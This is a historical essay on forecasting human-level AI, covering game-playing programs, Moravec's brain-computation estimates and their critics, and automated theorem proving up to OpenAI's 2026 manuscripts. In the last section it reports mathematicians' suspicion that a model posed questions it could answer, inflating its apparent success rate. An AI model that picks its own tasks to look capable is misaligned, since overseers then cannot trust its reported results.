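A match tests a person and a machine on the same task under the same rules, unlike the postal figures and the Robbins proof. Its result can also be compared with a long series of ratings. Moravec's chart shows chess programs climbing from about 800 points in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. This long climb preceded what newspapers treated as a sudden event. At the average pace, a program needs some seventeen years to get from 2000, the level of a strong club player, to 2800, Kasparov's level in 1997. The date of "human-level" chess can therefore shift by about that much depending on which human is meant.

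But a match measures strength on a particular day against an opponent who may have been unable to prepare. IBM refused to show Kasparov the records of Deep Blue's calculations during the match, and he had almost no published information about the machine to study. Schaeffer's team kept the games against Oldbury secret until after the Tinsley match, and switched off Chinook's prepared surprises in every earlier event. They also changed the evaluation function, so most of Tinsley's study of the program was probably wasted. Human champions keep secrets too, but their opponents can usually look up years of their games. Murakami had hundreds of Logistello's games and a published account of its methods and still lost every game, which is another reason the Othello result is the most convincing of the three.

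### Go

In the same years, programs could not beat champions at Go, the East Asian board game in which players surround territory with stones. A player has around 250 legal moves each turn, so four turns give about 3.9 billion sequences. Evaluating a position was an even bigger problem, because the stones are all alike and the value of each depends on patterns across the whole board that experts recognise but couldn't reduce to a formula.

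In 1996 Dubuque pointed to Go as a game where brute-force search "fails miserably", and he was right about that method. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. It still searched, but it used neural networks for the tasks that programmers had been unable to solve. One network learned which moves were worth considering, first from human games and then by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position.

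In this respect AlphaGo resembled Logistello, which ran on a cheap PC in Princeton, more than IBM's Deep Blue. Someone trying to guess in 1997 how machines would progress beyond chess would have done better to study Logistello.

### Whether chess needed thought

Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov in 1996 had already started an argument about what it meant. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of a New York Times report, collected several answers. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He considered a machine that played it better than people no more important than a pocket calculator. Hofstadter, who had once regarded chess as a creative activity like music, said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

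Dubuque's essay gives this view some support from solved chess endings. In one ending with a queen and pawn against a queen, perfect play sends the white king around the board more than once before the pawn can safely advance, and specialists doubted that anyone could ever understand the reasons in detail. If this is typical, the plans and themes that people admire in chess may be aids for players who can't see far ahead, which a machine that searches deeply enough doesn't need.

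IBM also played down the idea that Deep Blue was intelligent, and according to Moravec its builders claimed no intelligence for it. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, reported that IBM's website said it did not. He objected that alpha-beta search with an evaluation function is one of the oldest techniques in AI, and that IBM's answer makes sense only if AI means imitating human thought. He suspected that IBM was avoiding a label with a bad reputation. That seems likely, because on the same web pages IBM credited "expert systems", a more respectable term, for what was really a table of memorised openings. A company's publicity is poor evidence of whether its machine is intelligent.

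Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, gave the best reply within days of the match, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He agreed that the machine was not intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched blindly. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that brain cells presumably work this way too.

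McDermott gave the example of a grandmaster who compares a position with 10,000 others he has studied. The right one just occurs to him, so people call it insight. If a computer makes the same 10,000 comparisons, everyone can see how laborious they are. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts a human player at 2 positions a second and Deep Blue at 200 million. By McDermott's argument, such figures count only the positions a player is aware of. He accepted that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue does, but denied that introspection could prove it.

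Hofstadter and McDermott used the same comparison to argue opposite points. Hofstadter said that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. The comparison can't settle whether Deep Blue thinks, because people agree that aeroplanes fly but had not agreed on what counts as thinking.

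Moravec went further than McDermott. Kasparov had sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, and Moravec thought an opponent who saw the play from outside was a better judge than engineers who knew how the machine worked. This argument is weaker than McDermott's, because Kasparov also suspected that people were secretly feeding the machine ideas. His impression is evidence of how strong the moves were, but little evidence of what produced them.

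### Moving the standard afterwards

Moravec also noticed that people tend to stop calling a task "intelligent" once a machine can do it. People called the first electronic calculators "giant brains" because arithmetic had needed human concentration and years of training, but within a few decades it was hard to see why anyone had been impressed. Korf described a similar process among researchers. Those in successful branches such as expert systems set up their own conferences and stopped calling their work AI, which left AI with its failures and untested ideas. Wos had a less charitable explanation, and told Obermiller that people don't want to think a machine can do something they can't.

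Changing one's mind about chess can be reasonable, even if Wos is right about the motive. People who thought that chess required general intelligence were in effect predicting that a champion machine would be able to do many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so they had good reason to conclude that they had been wrong about what chess required. The change becomes an excuse only if they refuse to say in advance what would count next time. In 1996 Hofstadter did specify music and literature, and said it would be terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. He had played EMI's mazurka at his piano the year before, so he had reason to fear that a computer might meet this standard.

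### Predicting the next task

If winning by search shows nothing general, machines should next succeed at tasks that resemble chess, and other tasks should require different methods. But if unimpressive mechanisms can add up to intelligence, success should eventually spread to tasks that look nothing like chess.

Searle's main argument contains neither prediction. In a 1999 exchange of letters with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he wrote that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness. This could be true whatever machines go on to do, so it can't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, did make a claim about ability. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* (1998) reports his view that machines might regularly beat grandmasters but would never match people intellectually, a prediction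 that no one could confirm by any given date.

Searle's remark about chess is easier to test. He contrasted it with football and war, where nobody can see everything. By that standard Go is as trivial as chess, and a program should have beaten its champions soon afterwards, but that took nearly nineteen years. Poker, where players hide their cards, should have been much harder than Go. In January 2017, ten months after AlphaGo's win, Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of poker. Dubuque's standard, the number of possible moves, was a better guide to Go. His further claim, that pure brute force would never produce the deepest mathematics, also concerned one method, so it didn't indicate when a program using another method might do so.

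McDermott and Moravec made bolder predictions, and were partly wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. McDermott expected computers to seem alive before they seemed intelligent, as cheap computing power went into sensors, wheels and grippers. Moravec pictured a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Yet by the early 2020s programs could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Conversation is only part of social interaction, but Moravec used it as his example of what machines would do once the flood had covered the highest peaks.

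They were right on the main point, that machines would succeed well beyond closed games using mechanisms that look just as blind as Deep Blue's. But the method that spread was neural network learning, which McDermott described in 1997 as one more tool that worked some of the time. He had also told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players, and Deep Blue won the following spring.

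## Extrapolation from computing power: Moravec's argument of 1998

Moravec and McDermott both expected machines to move on from chess to quite different skills, but only Moravec calculated a date. He estimated how much computing a human brain does and when $1,000 would buy that much. He chose this price because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once they cost less than people.

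### From a retina to a brain

The calculation begins with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and by 1998 robot engineers had written programs that do much the same job.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
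3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all brain tissue computes as densely as the retina, the whole brain is worth 100 million MIPS.
5. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put a personal computer of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, about a million times too slow. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, which would last until 2017 at one a year, or until 2027 at one every 18 months.

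Moravec's own date was the 2020s, with the necessary power in home computers "before 2030".

Moravec's estimate assumes very efficient programs. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a neuron. A program would have to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each one.

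The fourth step is the weakest. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation" that would have to do until something better came along. Even the ratio of brain size to retina size is imprecise. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume is then at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is at least 30,000 times as large. The measurements he gave in 2000 imply a ratio of about 48,000.

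But if the true ratio is 30,000 instead of 100,000, the date moves by less than three years, even at the slower rate of doubling. The argument's main strength is that computers were improving fast enough for a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power to change the date only modestly.

### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec used chess to test his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Deep Blue's speed at chess was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of that figure. Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal, so by this reasoning Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30. Moravec found this plausible for the best player in history and took it as support for his estimate.

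Moravec had no independent measure of how efficiently Kasparov used his brain for chess. If he had put the brain at 10 million MIPS, the efficiency would have been about a third, and at 10 billion it would have been about 1/3,000. Either figure could have seemed plausible. The match suggests at most that the brain's computing power is no less than 3 million MIPS.

Othello provides a second test. Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0 on an ordinary PC, which by Moravec's figures ran at little more than 100 MIPS. By the same reasoning, Murakami's brain was no more than about one-millionth efficient at Othello. It's hard to believe that Kasparov used his brain 30,000 times as efficiently as Murakami did. More likely, the efficiency figure depends mostly on the game and the program, in which case it can't confirm an estimate of the brain's computing power.

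### The long stall and the thaw

Moravec had to explain why progress should be quick after 1998 even though fifty years of work had produced machines with, in his words, barely "insect mentality". He argued that AI researchers had hardly benefited from faster computers. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS available throughout.

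| Period | Machines in AI laboratories | Approximate price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1960s | Supercomputers of the day | $10 million | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | Digital's PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Digital's VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Workstations such as the Sun-3 | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

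Budgets shrank after the 1960s and the number of researchers grew, so laboratories used improvements in hardware to buy cheaper computers rather than faster ones. By 1990 they had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and the power of each machine began to rise. Moravec says it then doubled every year.

Moravec argued that machines reached several milestones in the 1990s because the hardware had finally started to improve. His best evidence came from his own field, robotics. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot with stereoscopic vision, took five hours to cover 30 metres. In the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS mapped corridors as they drove, and by 2000 his laboratory was building detailed three-dimensional maps with 1,000 MIPS. Speech recognition improved in a similar way. In 1992 a program called Sphinx II could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation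 and 100 MIPS of special circuits.

Chess works as a comparison group. Computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess programmers for the publicity, so chess programs avoided the stall in computing power. Their ratings rose steadily through the decades when robots barely improved.

AARON fits this account badly. Cohen's program began to colour its own pictures after he realised that brightness matters more than hue, which he could not have learned from a faster computer.

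### The landscape of skills

Moravec relied on the same argument when he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. In 1998 he thought the flood had reached the foothills, chess and theorem proving, and would cover the peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048.

The height of a skill is the computing power a machine needs to match people at it, which depends on how well evolution has prepared people for it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. Our ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but had reasoned abstractly for perhaps less than 100,000.

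Moravec illustrated the difference with an imaginary surgeon who rewires a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. This brain would calculate a million times faster than the early computers. Real people are slow at sums because they use circuits that evolved for other work.

The image predicts an order as well as a date, so people can test it long before 2048.

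### EQP measured in seconds of brain time

Moravec's most impressive example of the thaw was the Robbins proof. He gave EQP's running time as five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, a figure that includes all fourteen of McCune's searches, not only the successful one. Multiplying that time by 50 million instructions a second gives the total work, which can be compared with a brain of 100 million MIPS.

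| | Computer time | Instructions | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen searches | 5 weeks | 151 trillion | 1.5 seconds |
| The successful search | 8 days | 35 trillion | 0.35 seconds |

If Moravec's estimate is right, a mathematician's brain does as much computing in a couple of seconds as EQP did in the whole project. A specialist who worked on the problem for 1,000 hours would have used ten million times as much computing as the successful search. Tarski and his students still failed, so a lack of raw computing power can't have held them back.

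Moravec could reply that his landscape predicts this. By his figures, a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. At one instruction a second, EQP's final search would take over a million years. People can't apply most of their brainpower to manipulating equations, so a weak machine can beat them at it.

This is a good reply, but it means the 100 million MIPS figure was irrelevant to when machines would prove the theorem. The timing depended on how much computing the best available program needed to prove it.

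The hardware stall still probably delayed results of this kind. On a 1-MIPS machine, the successful search would have taken 400 days and all fourteen nearly five years, so McCune could hardly have run one search after another to find good settings. Much faster machines were available in the 1980s, but EQP did not exist until the early 1990s. Moravec credited the Cray 2 supercomputer with a billion computations a second. At that speed all fourteen searches would have taken less than two days, although a Cray built for numerical work would probably have run EQP more slowly.

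One of the prover's shortcuts cut the number of inferences drawn from a pair of equations "in some cases from millions to tens", according to McCune's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. That is a reduction by a factor of around 100,000, as large as the gain in computer power between 1960 and 1990. The shortcut applied only to some pairs, so it sped up the whole search by less than that. Even so, a 1980s prover running on a 1996 computer might well have failed to find the proof, so the proof is poor evidence that hardware alone determines when human-level AI arrives.

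### Disputed estimates of the brain

The journal published several commentaries with Moravec's replies. In one, Anders Sandberg objected to measuring the brain by volume. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too low. But by his reasoning the estimate was too high, because scaling up from the retina by those multiples gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS.

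Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and should get the most computing out of a given volume. He had once used neuron counts himself, but switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004). The switch raised his estimate tenfold.

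Sandberg's other calculation did give a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 100 million columns of neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 100 trillion links. With 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the signals at every synapse, the junction between two neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 100 billion MIPS. He regarded this as close to an upper limit and Moravec's figure as a lower limit, because the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly.

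In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom describes a much more demanding project, Blue Brain, which set out to simulate individual neurons in detail. Simulating the whole brain at that level would take about 20 trillion MIPS.

| Method | MIPS for a whole brain | Change in Moravec's date, at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scaled up by number of neurons (Moravec, 1991) | 10 million | 5 years earlier |
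| Retina scaled up by volume (Moravec, 1998) | 100 million | None |
| Signals between columns (Sandberg) | 10 billion | 10 years later |
| Signals at every synapse (Bostrom) | 100 billion | 15 years later |
| Detailed simulation of neurons (Blue Brain, from Bostrom) | 20 trillion | 26 years later |

The highest estimate is two million times the lowest, but the dates differ by only about thirty years. That is still a wide range for anyone who wants to know whether human-level machines will arrive in their lifetime.

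Moravec rejected estimates based on counting signals, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". A computer adds two numbers with far fewer operations than a brain does, and the same may be true of many other tasks. His method also has an advantage over Sandberg's and Bostrom's, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside cells. When another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that tiny structures inside neurons might do important computing, Moravec could answer that the retina contains them too. A vision program still produces the same output as the retina with 1,000 MIPS.

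Moravec could compare neural tissue with a working program only in the case of the retina. No program matched the output of the parts of the cortex that handle language or planning, so nobody could check whether that tissue does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina.

### Whether hardware sets the date

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the brain estimate for the sake of argument but questioned the link between computing power and progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he pointed out that chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all improved with faster machines, but that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computing power (Hanson, 1998). They had worked instead on problems where programs failed because they lacked knowledge. Moravec's examples therefore came from the fields where his claim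 was most likely to be true.

Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computing power and knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but thought that under the conditions of the time hardware was "the pacing factor".

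Hanson also asked what would follow if hardware did set the pace. A government could then speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each and computing power doubles every year, so they reach 100 million MIPS each in year 20. A group of 125 researchers with machines eight times as powerful would get there in year 17, and ten researchers with $10 million machines would get there in year 14.

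But he doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". His own example therefore requires both enough computing power and enough experiments. Hanson argued that ignoring the second requirement leads to an absurd conclusion, because if any number of people could work in parallel without loss, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap.

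Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, objected that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but little came of it. He considered speed necessary but thought a machine also needs the right structure. Moravec replied that a human brain is only 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, and AI researchers had been working with a hundred-million-fold shortfall in computing power.

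The mouse example shows why too little hardware can make success impossible, but it doesn't show that enough hardware makes success likely. Elephants don't do algebra, even though *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) puts their brains at about five times the size of a human's.

Moravec makes a better argument for putting hardware first in that essay. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and that engineers learned to refine wings once they had some clumsy aeroplanes to experiment with. Similarly, fast computers let researchers try many inefficient programs and improve the ones that work. McCune did something like this with his fourteen searches. Hardware then helps to produce the software, though we can't tell from the argument how long the experiments will take.

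### Moravec's earlier dates

In the 1978 essay, Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow for human equivalence. He thought the gap could close in ten years, "perhaps by the next decade", but this forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

Critics more often cite his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. This is unfair to the book. Moravec wrote there that if trends continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He titled the section "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. The 2010 date was for a supercomputer, which he later said nobody would devote to human-level AI.

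Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power kept rising. The 1978 essay implies at most about 1 million MIPS, since a PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS. By 1988 his estimate was 10 million, and by 1998 it was 100 million. His predicted date for a $1,000 machine matching the brain nevertheless stayed near 2030, because computers had begun to improve faster. The two changes happened to cancel out, so the stable date is less reassuring than it looks.

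Moravec was also less careful in conversation to distinguish having the hardware from having the AI. His published calculation supports only a date for the hardware, but when David Villa asked in the commentaries why nobody should build an expensive machine sooner, Moravec said he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom treated hardware and software separately. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate between 2004 and 2008, and his own higher estimate between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether power doubled every 12 or 18 months. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

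Bostrom expected programmers to base the software on the brain's learning methods. A newborn's cortex seems fairly uniform and flexible. In one experiment, scientists redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. If the same tissue can learn either job, perhaps a few general learning rules are enough. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know these rules well enough by about 2012.

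The hardware forecast was accurate. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L performed 260 trillion operations a second, more than twice Moravec's figure for the brain. Bostrom noted that month that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Moravec expected AI to arrive only once machines were cheap, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that reaching the estimated power was not enough by itself. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only outlined "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033, which he gave less than a 50% chance.

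Bostrom's guess about software was partly right. General learning rules, applied to large and fairly uniform networks, worked for many tasks. But the rule that succeeded was back-propagation, which he had thought unsuitable because it "doesn't scale well". It was already being used to read ZIP codes in 1989. Researchers had the essential method in 1998, but they didn't know how well it would work with more computing power and examples. This supports Moravec's argument more than the events of 2005 do.

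People still base forecasts on the brain. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Her wide range reflects the uncertainty better than Moravec's single date.

### What $1,000 buys in the 2020s

In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5080, at $999. By its specifications, it performs about 56 trillion arithmetic operations a second at ordinary precision. If one operation counts as one instruction, that is 56 million MIPS, a little over half of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $2,000 is a fairer budget. The RTX 5090 launched at about that price and performs about 105 trillion operations a second, roughly his full estimate. Shops often charged more, and the card also needs a computer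 to run in, but on this measure Moravec's hardware forecast was right to within a few years.

By contrast, an ordinary processor, such as a good 16-core desktop chip, runs at a few hundred thousand MIPS (million instructions per second), and the target is hundreds of times higher. If speed doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take more than another decade.

The graphics card should arguably count, because detecting edges in images, the task on which Moravec based his estimate, is the kind of work it does best. But Moravec had doubted that such hardware would be much use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, when the computer on his desk already gave him 20. Graphics cards also consist of many small processors, but neural networks run well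 on them because most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. So the usefulness of the hardware depended on which software turned out to work.

Moravec was more clearly wrong about whether anyone would pay for the computing power before it was cheap. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of inexpensive people. Yet companies have spent far more than that on training single AI systems, years before comparable power was cheap. His own paper helps explain why. He observed that every copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated, and he imagined factories training robots on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them. One expensive training run can serve millions of customers, so companies didn't need to wait until a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000.

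### The order in which the water rose

Moravec's landscape was right about the lower slopes, since machines mastered arithmetic long before chess, and chess long before conversation or housework. But a single label can cover skills that need very different amounts of computing power. He placed both theorem proving and chess in the foothills, although EQP needed only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's effective speed.

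The order of progress on the peaks is harder to reconcile with the image, because fluent conversation came before housework. By 2026 many people used chatbots for advice on personal matters, but social interaction also involves reading faces and much else that written conversation lacks, so that peak is only partly under water. Locomotion has also improved greatly, with driverless taxis in several cities and robots that walk over rough ground. Hand-eye coordination lags behind. Factory robots handle known objects quickly and precisely, but no household robot tidies an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as an ordinary adult.

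Moravec's timetable for robots is a more precise test, because he specified the computing power needed at each stage. In 2000 he expected the first "universal robots" by perhaps 2010. They would be as big as people, have 5,000 MIPS and be programmable for almost any simple chore. Later generations would need 100,000 MIPS to learn from experience and 5 million MIPS to simulate tasks before doing them. Ordinary personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but the robots did not appear.

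He also predicted small robot vacuum cleaners that would learn their way around a home, using a navigation system with 1,000 MIPS. In 2002 the American company iRobot began selling the Roomba, which had a tiny fraction of that computing power. It made no map, and covered the floor by changing direction when it bumped into things. The versatile robot he had predicted, however, needed more than computing power.

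It probably needed examples to learn from, among other things. People had put vast amounts of text online, from which a program could learn how conversations go. There was no comparable record of what hands feel and do when washing dishes or folding shirts, so engineers had to collect it with robots or in simulations. Hanson's distinction between fields limited by computing power and fields limited by knowledge explains this order better than the heights in Moravec's landscape. The distinction would have been hard to use in 1998, though, because few people then thought of conversation as the field with plenty of data.

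## How long each field took to get from first success to human level

Moravec used the price of computers to estimate when machines would reach human level. Another approach uses the later history of theorem proving, mail sorting and painting, and counts the years from the first success in each field until programs did the same work as well as people. The count starts in 1995 or 1996 for all three. The end is harder to date because it depends on which people and which measure one chooses, and nobody has published the measure for mail.

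### Twenty-two million small algebra problems

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to tackle a huge number of questions much like the Robbins problem. Volunteers took the 4,694 simplest laws for a single operation, written ◇, and tried to work out for every pair whether the first law implies the second. For example, if x ◇ y has the same value for every x and y, then x ◇ y = y ◇ x. But x ◇ y = y ◇ x doesn't imply that you can move brackets. If ◇ means taking the average, the order of x and y doesn't matter, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

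*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the volunteers had settled all 22,028,942 such pairs by April 14, 2025. They checked the proofs with Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. About 37% of the implications hold. Only 10,657 of these needed their own proof, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

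Search programs of EQP's type did most of the proving. One was Prover9, McCune's successor to Otter. On its default settings, it can prove within a second everything on the list that follows from a given law, except for two laws and their mirror images, which take somewhat longer. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, gave all 22 million questions to a newer prover, Vampire, without letting it use one answer to derive another. Vampire proved every true implication and refuted all but 1,062 of the false ones. Of those 1,062, 310 have only infinite counterexamples. Any counterexample to the Robbins conjecture would also have had to be infinite.

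People did the rest, including about two dozen false implications that each needed a specially invented counterexample. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The provers' settings still mattered as much as they had for McCune. In a side project on longer laws, Prover9 took several hours to find one proof with broad settings, but only 0.2 seconds once somebody had found good ones. Language models contributed little. ChatGPT guessed a useful set of rewriting rules for one law, but Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the hard cases such models produced no ideas beyond what the volunteers could already propose.

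The proofs were often as hard to learn from as EQP's. One had 62 steps and was so opaque that Tao asked for a replacement, by human or automated means. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that breaks such proofs into lemmas and tries two provers on each. The tool cut this proof to 20 steps and another from 151 to 10.

The project supplied the breadth that EQP's single proof lacked, but its laws use the operation at most four times, and most of the implications between them are far easier to settle than the Robbins problem. The date of 2025 is misleading because McCune released his last version of Prover9 in 2009, so a program could probably have settled most of these implications fifteen years before anyone asked about them.

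### Contests and benchmarks

Nobody timed mathematicians on the 22 million questions, but the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, provides human scores. In 2024, people translated that year's six problems into formal language, and Google DeepMind tried two programs on them. The programs were AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

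A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit. Both scored 35, enough for gold, which about a tenth of contestants win. The olympiad's markers graded Google's answers. OpenAI chose three former medallists, who marked its answers blind and had to agree, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

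Harder tests followed, including FrontierMath, which the research institute Epoch AI runs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes the FrontierMath problems as expert-level. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks. However, FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a good score doesn't establish how a program will do on problems whose answers nobody knows.

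AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, worked on problems where there was still room for improvement. A language model proposes programs, other software scores what they produce, and the best programs go into the next round. By late May 2025, a team of mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

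### The manuscripts of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That is less than half the eight days EQP took, though the newer model ran on far more powerful hardware. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

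On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people helped much less during the work than McCune, who adjusted EQP's settings between fourteen searches. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, regards this claim as unverified until other people can run the model.

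In 1997 nobody could say how often a prover would solve an open question. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate for its model, which received about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family of papers answers one problem, the model solved 9% of them. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it thought significant. The rate could also be a weaker guide to famous problems than it seems. Some mathematicians suspected that the model had posed certain questions itself because they were so specific, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and a model that picks its own questions can pick ones it can answer.

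It is also uncertain how many of the proofs are correct. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found it. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

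Even the more prominent results needed corrections. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI referee, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

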